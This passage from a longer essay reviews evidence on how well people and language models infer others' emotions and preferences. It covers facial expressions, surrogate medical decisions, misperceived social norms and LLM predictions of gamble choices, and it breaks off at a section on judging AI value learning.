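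In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, who began with different views about emotions, published a review of the evidence on what faces reveal. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but on average less than 30% of the time. At other times angry people may smile while planning their revenge, cry or go quiet. People also scowl when they are concentrating hard or have a stomach ache.

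These results are consistent with the agreement about photographs, because they address a different question. An onlooker needs to know how often a scowling person is angry, which depends partly on how common anger is and how often people scowl for other reasons. Suppose that people are angry in 100 of every 1,000 moments and scowl in 30 of those. If they also scowl in 45 of the other 900, only 30 of the 75 scowls, or 40%, come from anger. Onlookers who all call every scowl angry would agree perfectly and be wrong 60% of the time. If people scowled in only 9 of the other moments, the same onlookers would be right 77% of the time. The scowl is evidence of anger in both cases, because it raises the chance of anger above the overall rate of 10%.

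Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols combined many studies of happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise in a 2021 meta-analysis. On average, people who felt one of these emotions showed the whole predicted expression about 13% of the time and at least part of it about 23% of the time. Durán and Fernández-Dols took this as evidence against the idea that each basic emotion produces its own facial signal. Zachary Witkower, Nicholas Rule and Jessica Tracy replied in 2023 that the same results show that emotions and their predicted expressions reliably occur together.

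A signal that appears in a quarter of cases can still be informative if it rarely appears otherwise, so the reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks faces reveal nothing. But it doesn't justify a test that treats a single photograph as having one correct answer, or concluding that nobody is angry because nobody is scowling.

In a 2021 study in *Nature*, Alan Cowen, Dacher Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries, and found that 16 kinds of facial expression tended to occur in similar situations around the world. This is good evidence that people make similar faces at, say, weddings and fireworks, but weaker evidence about what they feel there, because the network that classified the expressions was trained on labels from human raters. Barrett raised this objection when the study appeared. If the raters shared a mistake about which feeling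 goes with a face, the network would have reproduced it when labelling the videos.

In 2012, Hillel Aviezer, Yaacov Trope and Alexander Todorov published a study that took its correct answers from the results of tennis points rather than from raters. The researchers showed people photographs of professional players who had just won or lost an important point. Viewers who saw only the faces could not tell the winners from the losers, while those who saw only the bodies could. The researchers still had to assume that players are pleased to win a point, but that assumption does not depend on how anyone's face looks.

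Researchers who want to find out how often angry people scowl have no independent record of who is angry, so they usually provoke people, ask them what they feel, or do both. Provoking people relies on another interpretation that nearly everyone shares, that people dislike being insulted, and asking them relies on the first-person reports that Mayer's team had decided not to use.

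## Beliefs about what others want, checked by asking them

When a patient is unconscious or has severe dementia, doctors often ask a relative to act as a surrogate and decide as the patient would have. This rule is known as substituted judgment. Surrogates are interpreters who know their target well. Researchers can check them more directly than they can check people looking at photographs of strangers, by asking the patient and the relative the same questions while the patient can still answer.

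### Relatives who predict a patient's wishes

*The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 studies that compared patients' treatment choices with their surrogates' predictions, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 151 imagined scenarios. In one scenario, a stroke has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine for months, and the patient is unlikely to wake. Patients said whether they would want doctors to try to restart their heart if it stopped, and surrogates separately predicted their answers. Over 19,526 such comparisons, surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

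Random guessing would be right half the time, so relatives do know something, though probably less than most families would expect. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than the next of kin the law would have appointed, and in several studies doctors did worse than relatives. In the review, discussing the patient's wishes beforehand made no clear difference. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024), which reports median agreement of 71%, does include a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed those wishes were more accurate. But according to *I Wish I Knew* (2025), a study of older couples, such conversations may only make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know.

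A surrogate can also score well without knowing anything about the particular patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* covers 200 pairs. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates predicted 96% of the answers correctly. But 195 of the 200 patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always guessed "yes" would have scored 97.5%. Only one of the five patients who refused it had a surrogate who predicted the refusal. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that would arise if surrogates said "yes" just as often but without regard to which patient they were predicting for:

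$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}} = \frac{0.960 - 0.951}{1 - 0.951} \approx 0.18$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. When the question was whether the patient would join a certain kind of clinical trial, kappa was −0.02.

In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) then compared surrogates with a rule that ignores the patient's personality and history. The rule predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, because surveys suggested that most Americans feel this way. In the scenarios where they could test both, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. They suspect that both did better than 68% because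 these scenarios were easier. The surrogates may have been right about different patients than the rule was, but any advantage they had from knowing the patient was offset by mistakes the rule did not make.

Some of those mistakes may come from projection, in which people infer someone else's wishes from their own. This is often sensible. A son who has never heard his mother mention breathing machines may do best to ask himself what he would want, and Armstrong thought people generally understand each other in much this way. But projection can also make people agree when they are wrong. If two brothers and a sister each consult their own wishes, their predictions about their mother will agree when the three are alike, whether or not she is like them.

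### When the whole family predicts

Frey, Hertwig and Herzog (2014), in *Surrogate Decision Making*, tested whether several relatives predict a patient's wishes better than one. In each of 64 Swiss families, they picked one member at random to play the patient and answer questions about 24 medical scenarios. The other members, about three per family, predicted the answers individually and then discussed them to reach a joint prediction. The researchers also calculated what a majority vote would have predicted.

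| Who predicts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| A relative picked at random | 67% |
| The relative the patient would choose | 68% |
| The relative the law would appoint | 70% |
| The family, after discussion | 71% |
| The family, by majority vote | 72% |

These differences are too small to show that any method is better. A majority of three relatives who are each right 67% of the time would be right only about 75% of the time, even if they erred independently, so families of this size could not have gained much from voting.

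The small gain from voting depended on how the researchers counted ties, which occurred in 17% of cases. Frey and colleagues expected relatives to overestimate how often patients want treatment, so they counted a tie as a prediction that the patient would refuse. When they counted ties the other way, accuracy fell to 64%, which is worse than asking one relative at random. The improvement therefore came partly from knowing in advance how families tend to err, which the votes alone could not have shown.

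As the researchers expected, relatives were biased towards predicting that patients would want treatment. Averaged over the methods, predictions were 85% accurate in scenarios where most patients wanted treatment but 70% accurate where most refused it. Perhaps relatives think that treating someone who would have refused is the safer mistake, in which case a whole family may make it together. Accuracy was lowest, at 60%, where patients were divided and knowing what most people want was little help. Consulting the whole family seemed to help in these scenarios, because only families that discussed or voted could distinguish, better than chance, the patients who wanted treatment from those who didn't.

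On the evidential reading, a relative's prediction is some evidence of what the patient wants, but a unanimous family may add less than it appears to. An accuracy of 67% means odds of about 2 to 1, and agreement among three relatives raises them to about 8 to 1 only if their errors are independent. A family's overall accuracy doesn't show how close a unanimous family comes to 8 to 1. To find out, one would have to count how often families were right when every member gave the same answer.

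These results don't refute the intersubjective standard, which concerns interpreters who have all the evidence. The relatives hadn't heard the answer from the patient, who was in another room and could have told them. But the results make the standard harder to apply, because few people will ever have better evidence about someone's wishes than a husband or a daughter.

### How far to trust the patient's answer

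The patients were imagining illnesses they did not have, and people's wishes about treatment can change over time and with their health. Someone who would refuse a breathing machine at 50 may accept one at 80. Ziegler and Tunney object to treating relatives as unreliable and patients' own advance decisions as nearly free of error (*The reality of life and death decisions*, 2016). When a patient's and a relative's answers differ, the patient may sometimes be the one who is mistaken.

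A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that patients have settled wishes but misreport them one time in ten, at random. If a relative is right about the settled wish with probability *a*, the two answers match when both are right about it or both are wrong:

$$0.9a + 0.1(1-a) = 0.68$$

This gives *a* ≈ 0.73, so with errors of this size, relatives would be only slightly more accurate than they seem. Relatives could have been right every time only if patients misreported their own settled wishes in 32% of cases.

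The calculation assumes that the person already has a settled wish to report. A healthy man of 40 who has never thought about dementia may make up an answer on the spot. If he does, a relative who predicts a different answer has not missed a wish he already held, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well the relative knows him.

### Who should decide

Many patients want a relative to decide even if the relative will sometimes be wrong. In another part of their study, Frey and colleagues asked 618 people online and 50 people from retirement homes to rank ways of making a medical decision for someone who cannot make it. Both groups put a surrogate the patient had chosen first. A statistical rule based on similar patients came last, though in other studies such rules have been about as accurate as relatives.

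A woman can give her sister the authority to make medical decisions for her. If the sister consents to an operation the woman would have refused, the doctors may operate, but the sister has still misjudged what the woman wanted.

Some surrogates are not trying to predict the patient's wishes. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* describes an American study in which 78% of surrogates thought more about the patient's well-being than about the patient's preferences. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had been surrogates about an algorithm that predicts what patients want. Twenty-one liked the idea, and the other five said they would not use it because they decided according to the patient's best interests. A common view was that surrogates should choose how to make the decision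 rather than be bound by the patient's preferences. When a family agrees on a treatment, its members may be agreeing about what is good for the patient, or about what they can live with. In that case, an observer who took their agreement as a shared judgment about the patient's values would misread both the family and the patient.

### Predictors built from the patient's own words

Some algorithms predict a patient's preferences from traits such as age, sex and religion. One ethical objection is that a decision about a patient should reflect that patient's own values rather than those of similar people. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) propose to address this objection by fine-tuning a language model on material from the individual patient, such as social media posts.

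Ethicists disagree about the proposal. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) rejects it in favour of a different AI tool. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026) defends it, noting that human surrogates are often inaccurate and that many find the responsibility very stressful. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) favours digital tools that help people make their own choices over tools that predict those choices.

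Researchers could test such a predictor the same way they test relatives, by asking patients what they want while the patients can still answer. A useful predictor would have to identify the few patients who refuse what nearly everyone else accepts, and be more than 60% accurate where patients are divided. High overall accuracy would not be enough, since always guessing "yes" was more accurate than the surrogates in the stroke study.

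A model trained on a woman's old messages might misread a joke about hospitals as a serious statement, but its mistakes would be less likely to come from a fear of letting her go, as her son's might. Agreement between the model and the son could therefore be better evidence of what she wants than agreement between the son and his brother, who may share that fear.

### What men in Riyadh thought of their neighbours

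Most people in a population can also privately hold an opinion while believing that most others hold the opposite one, which social scientists call pluralistic ignorance. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) looked for it among 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh, where few wives worked outside the home.

The men came in groups of about 30 from the same part of the city, and on average each knew 15 of the others in the room. They were asked whether women should be allowed to work outside the home, and answered anonymously on their phones. Each man then guessed how many of the others had said yes, and the closest guess won a $20 gift card. In all, 87% had said yes, and about three-quarters of the men guessed too low.

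The researchers then told half of the men the true figure for their group. Every man could choose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that helps women find jobs. Of the men who had not heard the figure, 23% chose the service. Hearing it raised the share by 9 percentage points, and the whole increase came from men who had guessed too low. Three to five months later, about 16% of the informed men's wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the other men's wives. About 6% had been to an interview, compared with 1%. The study was too small to show whether more of them found work.

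This is a difficulty for the conventionalist standard. Suppose people in Riyadh assume that a man disapproves of women working if his wife stays at home and he never raises the subject. The standard then implies that most of these men disapproved. Yet the men who heard the figure apparently took it as news about what their neighbours already thought, much as Ruth's friends would have if she had told them about the flat by the sea.

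The result fits the intersubjective standard better, because the men's opinions of each other moved towards the truth once they had better evidence. They had lacked that evidence partly because people didn't talk about the subject. In a later national survey, Bursztyn and colleagues found that men who often discussed it with male friends and relatives misjudged others only slightly, while men who rarely did misjudged them badly.

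The men might have said yes only to please the researchers. To test this, the researchers surveyed about 1,500 men across the country and asked half of them indirectly. These men saw a list of opinions and reported how many they agreed with, but not which ones. Some of them saw a list that also included the statement about women working, and the difference in the average count between the longer and shorter lists shows what share agreed with it. This method gave 80% support, and asking directly gave 82%.

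That comparison is better evidence of sincerity than the sign-ups are. If the men in Riyadh had said yes only to look modern, telling the others that 87% had said yes might have changed their behaviour just as much.

The share of men who guessed too low is also less striking than it looks. The true figure was 87%, which left little room to guess too high, so men who were merely unsure would usually have guessed too low. But the sign-ups suggest that the men acted on their low guesses, whatever the reason for them.

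The wording of the question matters too. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers* describes a survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh. The researchers found much the same underestimate when they used the original questions, but markedly different patterns when they asked how a woman's job affects her family. A student may think that women should be allowed to work and also that children suffer when their mothers work. Anyone testing whether other people judge this student's views correctly must first decide which of these opinions to test.

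### Guesses about climate action

The Global Climate Change Survey, part of the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022, asked nearly 130,000 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and how many out of 100 people in their country would do so. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) reports that 69% of people worldwide said they were willing, but people believed that only 43% were.

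People who work on environmental policy make the same mistake. In *United Nations Environment Assembly attendees underestimate public willingness to contribute*, Fang, Ettinger and Innocenti (2025) found it among people who attended the assembly in 2024.

Language models can reproduce the mistake. Powdthavee and Geiger gave four models from 2024 and 2025 each country's name and some statistics, including how many people there were willing to contribute, and asked them to predict how many the public believed were willing. The most accurate, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by only about 5 percentage points on average. A model that relied on the public's beliefs about itself would underestimate people's willingness, but these models were given the true figure and could distinguish it from what people believed.

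One might expect people to misjudge the public because they mostly know people like themselves. Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, tested this explanation with mathematical models of social networks. (Homophily is the tendency to associate with similar people.) In a survey they used, 67% of Americans supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, but the average guess was 37%. Let *f* be the share of supporters in the population, and suppose that a supporter has a chance *a* of knowing any given fellow supporter and a chance *b* of knowing any given opponent. In a large population, the share of supporters among a supporter's acquaintances is then

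$$\frac{fa}{fa+(1-f)b}$$

If two-thirds of people support the tax and everyone is twice as likely to know someone on their own side, supporters see 80% support and opponents see 50%. The population average is 70%, slightly above the true figure. In these models, supporters underestimate support only if they associate disproportionately with opponents, which seems unlikely. Media coverage that gave opponents too much space could produce the observed error, but evidence that coverage as a whole does this is mixed.

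Another explanation is that people who are unsure of a percentage guess towards the middle. In *Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups*, Guay, Marghetis and colleagues (2025) attribute this overestimation to how people estimate proportions in general rather than to anything specific about the groups. If this were the whole explanation, a low guess about support for climate policy would be little evidence of how people see their neighbours' values.

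Uncertainty that pulls guesses towards 50% probably explains part of the gap, but it can't turn 67% into 37%. Both that guess and the worldwide guess of 43% are below 50%. To get 37% by averaging the truth equally with a prior expectation, people would have to start by expecting only 7% support. Something else must therefore be making people expect too little of each other on this subject.

The cases that researchers choose to study also give a skewed picture of how often shared beliefs are wrong. Researchers are more likely to run a survey when they suspect a misperception, and they get little recognition for showing that people are right about what their neighbours want. These results show that most people in a country can misjudge each other in the same direction, but not how often widespread agreement is mistaken, which one would need to know to decide how much weight to give it as evidence.

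### The survey answer as one more reading

Someone who trusts agreement among interpreters could reply that survey answers are no better as evidence of what people want. A man who says he would give 1% of his income is interpreting himself, perhaps too favourably, and his neighbours' lower estimate may be closer to the truth. The theorem about planners and rewards applies to what he says as well as what he does.

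Experiments by Kevin Tiede and colleagues in Germany and the United States give this reply some support. Milligan (2026), in *Correcting climate 'misperceptions' may not boost climate action*, reports that 37% of participants in one survey said they would donate 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did so when they had the chance. If donations show what people want, participants greatly exaggerated how much they wanted to give.

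But the participants' readings of each other were no better by this measure. They guessed that 34% of the others had said they would donate, which was slightly too low, and that 23% had actually done so, which was nearly six times too high. Judging people by what they do rather than by what they say therefore turns a small underestimate into a large overestimate. (Tiede cautions that the two figures are hard to compare, because people might have given more if they had had longer to think or could have chosen the charity.)

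The reply is also weak because the interpreters in most of these studies were trying to predict what the target would say. A daughter who predicts that her father will refuse a breathing machine, and then hears him accept it, will usually say she got him wrong. She could insist that he doesn't know what he wants, but she would need a reason, and her brothers' having made the same prediction would be a weak one.

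## Language models that infer preferences as people do

If a model trained on human writing has learned how people read one another, as Armstrong hoped, it should interpret a choice much as people do. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested this with five models from 2024 and also asked them to predict people's choices. The models matched people's interpretations of choices much better than they predicted the choices themselves.

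### Predicting which gamble people choose

The predictions were about choices between gambles, such as $5 for certain or an even chance of $10. Liu and colleagues took 9,831 of these problems from choices13k, a dataset of about 13,000 problems, each answered by at least 15 people. They compared the models' predictions with people's choices and with the simple rule of always picking the gamble with the higher expected value, which is the average payoff over many plays. Both options in the example have an expected value of $5.

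When OpenAI's GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions correlated 0.94 with the expected-value rule, compared with only 0.48 for people's real choices. The error figures that Liu and colleagues also report imply that most people picked the gamble with the higher expected value in about 74% of problems, while GPT-4o predicted that choice in about 97%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the models assume people are more rational than they are. But GPT-4o may simply have calculated which gamble paid more and given that answer regardless of who was choosing. The prompt encouraged this by describing a person choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received". When GPT-4o had to answer immediately, without first working through the arithmetic, its predictions correlated only 0.28 with the rule. Liu and colleagues found that the immediate answers of a similar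 model, GPT-4-Turbo, sometimes seemed not to depend on the probabilities at all.

In a follow-up experiment, Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o that the chooser was a man or woman of a certain age, or a monkey. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated about 0.97 with the expected-value rule for the men and women and 0.87 for the monkey. The monkey predictions were also closer to what people actually chose (0.63, against 0.53 to 0.55 for the predictions about people). Liu and colleagues reasonably take this as support for their conclusion, since the less rational predictions were more accurate. But 0.87 is very high for a monkey, and it is easier to explain if GPT-4o was mostly calculating expected value than if it had a settled view of how each kind of chooser behaves.

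### Reading a liking from a choice

For the second task, Liu and colleagues borrowed an experiment from *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making* (Jern, Lucas and Kemp, 2017). Jern and colleagues gave 85 students a set of 47 cards, each showing someone's choice between groups of items. The chosen group always included an item X. Half the students read that the items were candies, and ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X. The other half read that the items were electric shocks to different parts of the body, and ordered the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a tolerance for X.

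Suppose one person chooses a bag with one black candy over a bag with one red candy. Another chooses a bag with a black and a red candy over a bag with one blue candy. Most people would say the first choice is better evidence that the chooser likes black candy, because the second person may just have wanted more candy.

Jern and colleagues reproduce this judgement by starting from a formula for how people choose and working backwards. The formula is the one that described the diner's choice between cake and salad, with the degree of rationality fixed at 1:

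$$P(\text{bag } j) = \frac{e^{U_j}}{\sum_k e^{U_k}}$$

Here U is the total worth of the candies in a bag to the person choosing. In the simplified version that Jern and colleagues work through, every candy is worth either 1 or 2, and before the choice there is a 40% chance that black is worth 2. Averaging over what the other candies might be worth gives these figures:

| | Black over red | Black and red over blue |
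|---|---|---|
| Chance of this choice if black is worth 1 | 41% | 71% |
| Chance of this choice if black is worth 2 | 64% | 86% |
| Chance that black is worth 2, after seeing the choice | 51% | 45% |

The last row comes from Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how likely it made the choice. For the first person,

$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.64}{0.4 \times 0.64 + 0.6 \times 0.41} \approx 0.51$$

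The second choice was likely whatever black was worth, so it moves the estimate less.

A ranking of all 47 choices by the estimated worth of X correlated with the students' average ranking at 0.98 for candies and 0.90 for shocks. Another version of the calculation, which ranks choices by the probability that X is the best of all the items, had correlations of 0.98 and 0.93, respectively.

The formula assigns a higher probability to choosing better options, and the students must have assumed the same, since nothing on the cards shows it. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman add that people often have false beliefs or plan badly. If someone mistook the black candy for chocolate, both the students' inference and the formula's result could be wrong.

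Liu and colleagues showed the models two choices at a time, asked which was the stronger sign of a preference, and built a ranking from the answers. The table gives the results of both tasks when the models reasoned step by step.

| Model | Predicted gambles and expected value | Predicted gambles and real choices | Candy ranking and people's ranking | Shock ranking and people's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
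| Llama-3-8B | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.87 |

GPT-4o followed the expected-value rule much more closely than Llama-3-70B did, and its rankings were closer to people's, but it was no better at predicting which gambles people would take.

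GPT-4o's rankings were also closer to the students' average than a typical student's ranking was. Individual students' rankings correlated 0.90 with the average for candies and 0.76 for shocks. (The comparison flatters GPT-4o a little, because Liu and colleagues ran it as many times as there had been students, which evens out stray answers.)

The shocks are the more interesting case because the students departed further from the rational calculation there. GPT-4o's ranking correlated 0.87 with theirs but at most 0.74 with either version of the calculation. If GPT-4o and the students were alike only in resembling the better version, their rankings would correlate at roughly 0.93 × 0.74, or 0.69. The actual correlation is higher, so they seem to have departed from that version in similar ways.

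Part of the extra agreement may come from an ambiguity in the question. One person accepts shocks X and A together rather than shock B alone, and another accepts X rather than A or B. The first probably finds X mild, while the second probably finds it milder than the others, and the two versions of the calculation differ on which choice is the better sign of tolerance. GPT-4o and the students may have mixed these two ideas of tolerance in similar proportions. Even so, GPT-4o had learned something about how people read choices that neither version captures alone, as Armstrong's proposal requires.

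### Whether the two tasks show the same assumption

Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' behaviour may seem human to us, even where it differs from what people do, because people expect others to act rationally and the models predict that they will. If so, people and models make the same mistake, and their agreement about someone's preferences is weaker evidence that they are right than it seems.

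However, "rational" means different things in the two tasks. In the gambles, it means picking the option with the higher expected value, while in the candy task, which involves no probabilities, it means only that people are more likely to take what they like more. A man who always takes the sure $5 because he hates risk is rational in the second sense. Someone could therefore rank the cards exactly as the students did and also predict perfectly which gambles people take.

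The students' assumption was probably even weaker than the one Liu and colleagues attribute to people. In another experiment, Jern and colleagues asked 30 people to compare pairs of choices that differed in such things as how often someone had made the same choice. The participants treated repeated choices as stronger evidence, though repetition would add no information if people always took what they liked best. In the simplified example, the formula likewise raises the chance that black is worth 2 from 51% to 61% after a second choice of black over red. People seem to expect others to choose what they like best fairly reliably, but with some slips or hidden reasons.

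A better test of whether people share the models' mistake would ask them to predict choices in the same gambles. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich, who found that people underestimate how cautious others are when most people are cautious, and how risk-seeking others are when most people seek risk. People therefore seem to err in the same direction as the models, but perhaps not by as much.

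*Can we use LLMs to bootstrap reinforcement learning?* (2025) compared models with human predictors in a different field, programs that help people change their health habits. The models' predictions about people described in short scenarios were as good as human raters', but neither fully matched how people really behaved. The models and raters may have made the same mistakes, but equal accuracy doesn't show that they did. Some raters said they would have needed to know more about the people in the scenarios.

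The 0.97 from the ranking task measures only agreement. It cannot show whether anyone's interpretation was correct, because the people on the cards were imaginary. Nobody had taken the black candy, so there was no fact about whether they liked it.

The 0.97 is also not directly comparable with the 0.61 for gambles. GPT-4o reasoned step by step and then answered only A or B, and Liu and colleagues compared its answers with the proportion of people who chose A. If these proportions follow a bell curve around one half, even a forecaster who always named the more popular gamble would reach only about 0.8. GPT-4o's 0.61 is still well below 0.8, but the shortfall is smaller than a comparison with 0.97 suggests.

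### Caution as a mistake or a preference

Suppose a woman can have $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100. The gamble has an expected value of $50, but she takes the $40. She may have miscalculated, or she may prefer certainty. Her choice is consistent with both explanations, so calling it irrational requires a normative assumption. An assistant choosing for her next time would take the gamble if it treated her choice as a mistake, but the $40 if it treated her choice as a preference.

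Economists usually accept that a rational person can be cautious. In expected utility theory, someone may rationally prefer a sure $50 to an even chance of $100, because the second $50 can be worth less to them than the first. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a working paper for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, applies this standard. It uses two questions from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky to illustrate how people violate it. In the first, you receive $1,000 and then choose between another $500 for certain and an even chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and then choose between losing $500 for certain and an even chance of losing $1,000.

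In both questions, the choice is between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first and gamble in the second, and no consistent attitude to the final sums can explain that. This is stronger evidence of a mistake than the example of the woman with the $40. But someone could still reply that people care about losing itself, not only about how much they end up with.

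The stakes in choices13k were small, which helps Liu and colleagues' argument. Participants received a tenth of a reward as a bonus, and it is hard to see why anyone would need to be cautious about a few dollars.

The same payment rule also causes a problem for the expected-value standard. According to the prompts, a participant whose reward was negative got no bonus. For example, a participant might choose between $3 for certain and an even chance of winning or losing $10. The gamble has an expected value of zero, so the standard picks the $3. But the $3 pays a bonus of 30 cents, while the gamble pays a dollar half the time, or 50 cents on average. A participant who wanted as much money as possible should gamble, and the standard would count this as irrational. Some of the gap between people's choices and the standard may come from problems like this one, although many participants probably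 never thought about it.

These objections apply more to the word "rational" than to the predictions. GPT-4o overestimated how often people would choose the gamble with the higher expected value, whether or not they had good reasons for choosing the other one.

### Newer models

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports the most direct later test of predictions. It compares 120 pairs of models with openly available weights. In each pair, the base model had learned only to continue text, while the other had been trained further, typically to give answers that people approve of. Both predicted more than 10,000 decisions that people had made in multi-round games, such as whether to accept an offer for splitting some money, or whether to buy from a seller who may have lied in earlier rounds.

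The base model was the better predictor in 213 of 235 comparisons. Shapira and colleagues think that the further training shifts predictions towards behaviour people endorse, whereas real players bluff and retaliate. But in single-round games, where players had no history with each other, the models with further training were the better predictors in 57 of 71 comparisons. Their predictions for these games were also closer to a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player would gain by changing only their own strategy.

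This matters for Armstrong's proposal because it suggests that a model can lose some of what it learned about people in pretraining. But it does not explain the choices13k result, because Shapira and colleagues also tested choices between lotteries, which are much like the gambles in choices13k, and the models with further training won 62 of those 90 comparisons.

Most other recent studies examine the choices models make when they take the tests themselves. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 Americans. The choices of leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, correlated with maximising expected value at between 0.86 and 1. People's choices correlated with it at only 0.14, probably because Ge and colleagues had picked gambles on which people depart from it most. Among the leading models, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched people most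 closely, at 0.42. Training in mathematics seemed to account for much of the difference between models that maximised expected value and models that didn't. Similarly, *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) found that models used in place of participants in business experiments came closer to the best decisions than people had.

Bini and colleagues gave several generations of models from four companies classic questions about human biases. More advanced models were more rational on questions about beliefs, which have right answers under probability theory, but more like people on questions about preferences. Gemini 1.5 Pro got all ten belief questions right, while the older Gemini 1.0 Pro got two. Claude 3 Opus gave the typical human answer to four of the six preference questions, while the older Claude 2 did so on one.

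These models date from 2023 and 2024, no later than the ones Liu and colleagues tested, so the finding does not show that the pattern has since faded. It does count against the idea that models simply become more rational as they improve. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that models that reason before answering obey the axioms of rational choice more often than models that don't. But the reasoning models almost always avoided options with unknown odds, which is neither what the axioms require nor what people do.

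A model's own choices may also be a poor guide to its predictions of other people's choices, as a good chess player can foresee a beginner's blunder without making it. GPT-4o's choices and predictions followed the expected-value rule similarly, with a correlation of 0.93 when it played the part of a participant and 0.94 when it predicted one. Later models would need to be tested before assuming the same of them.

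A model and people may make the same choices for different reasons. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, had 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choose between standard and premium versions of products. Like people, every model picked the premium version more often when the purchase was described as a treat rather than a routine replacement. According to the theory being tested, people do this because a treat makes them care less about price and more about quality. In the ten models where Sun and colleagues could measure these changes, both appeared in only 26% of the combinations of model and description. Two choosers who weigh price differently can agree at today's prices and disagree after a sale begins. Similarly, GPT-4o's agreement with the students over 47 cards might not extend to other kinds of choices.

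So models that reason step by step still tend to choose as if only expected value mattered. There is little evidence on whether they still expect people to choose this way, and it is mixed. All of this later work is about making or predicting choices, so it doesn't show whether newer models would rank the candy cards as people do.

More reasoning does not seem to fix poor predictions. *OmniSimulator* (2026) found that letting Qwen3 models reason at length brought little or no consistent improvement when they simulated real users. Training on records of what people did is more promising. Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz trained a language model on choices13k in 2023, and it predicted people's choices about as well as models built for that purpose. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) describes another model trained on the same data, whose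 written reasoning came to mention risk-seeking and the way a choice is framed. A model trained like this could learn from the records how many people take the $40, but not whether those people were making a mistake.

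## The charge that training text only collects untested interpretations

Armstrong's shortcut is to tell an AI to take a collection of psychology research as roughly true, so it relies on what psychologists have written about other people. Armstrong thought this one instruction might be enough for an AI that already understood human concepts. When a commenter on *Preferences and biases, the information argument* asked whether the shortcut would produce the right assumptions, Armstrong answered "No", but said it might come closer than other approaches and that someone might be able to refine it.

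Research on autism shows how the instruction could go wrong. Many autistic people make little eye contact, and psychologists have often taken this as a sign that they have little interest in other people. In 1943, the psychiatrist Leo Kanner wrote of a "powerful desire for aloneness". Jaswal and Akhtar (2018), in *Being versus appearing socially uninterested*, object that many autistic people say this is wrong. Some say they look away because eye contact is painful, or because they can listen better without looking at the speaker's face. The Gusii of Kenya also make less eye contact than Westerners do, but people don't conclude that they dislike company. An AI that took the older research as roughly true might leave autistic people alone when they wanted friends. If they then stopped trying to make friends, the AI would seem to have been right to leave them alone.

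### The charge in five steps

A critic of learning values from text could generalise from this case:

1. Text about what people value consists largely of other people's interpretations.
2. Hardly anyone has checked those interpretations against anything independent.
3. A model trained on the text learns the usual interpretation.
4. The people who rate the model's answers share that interpretation, so they approve of it.
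5. Their approval therefore adds no support.

On this account, the raters are like a man who starts a rumour, later hears it from a neighbour and takes that as confirmation. The rumour may still be true, but hearing it again gives him no further reason to believe it.

### What "judging well" was measured against

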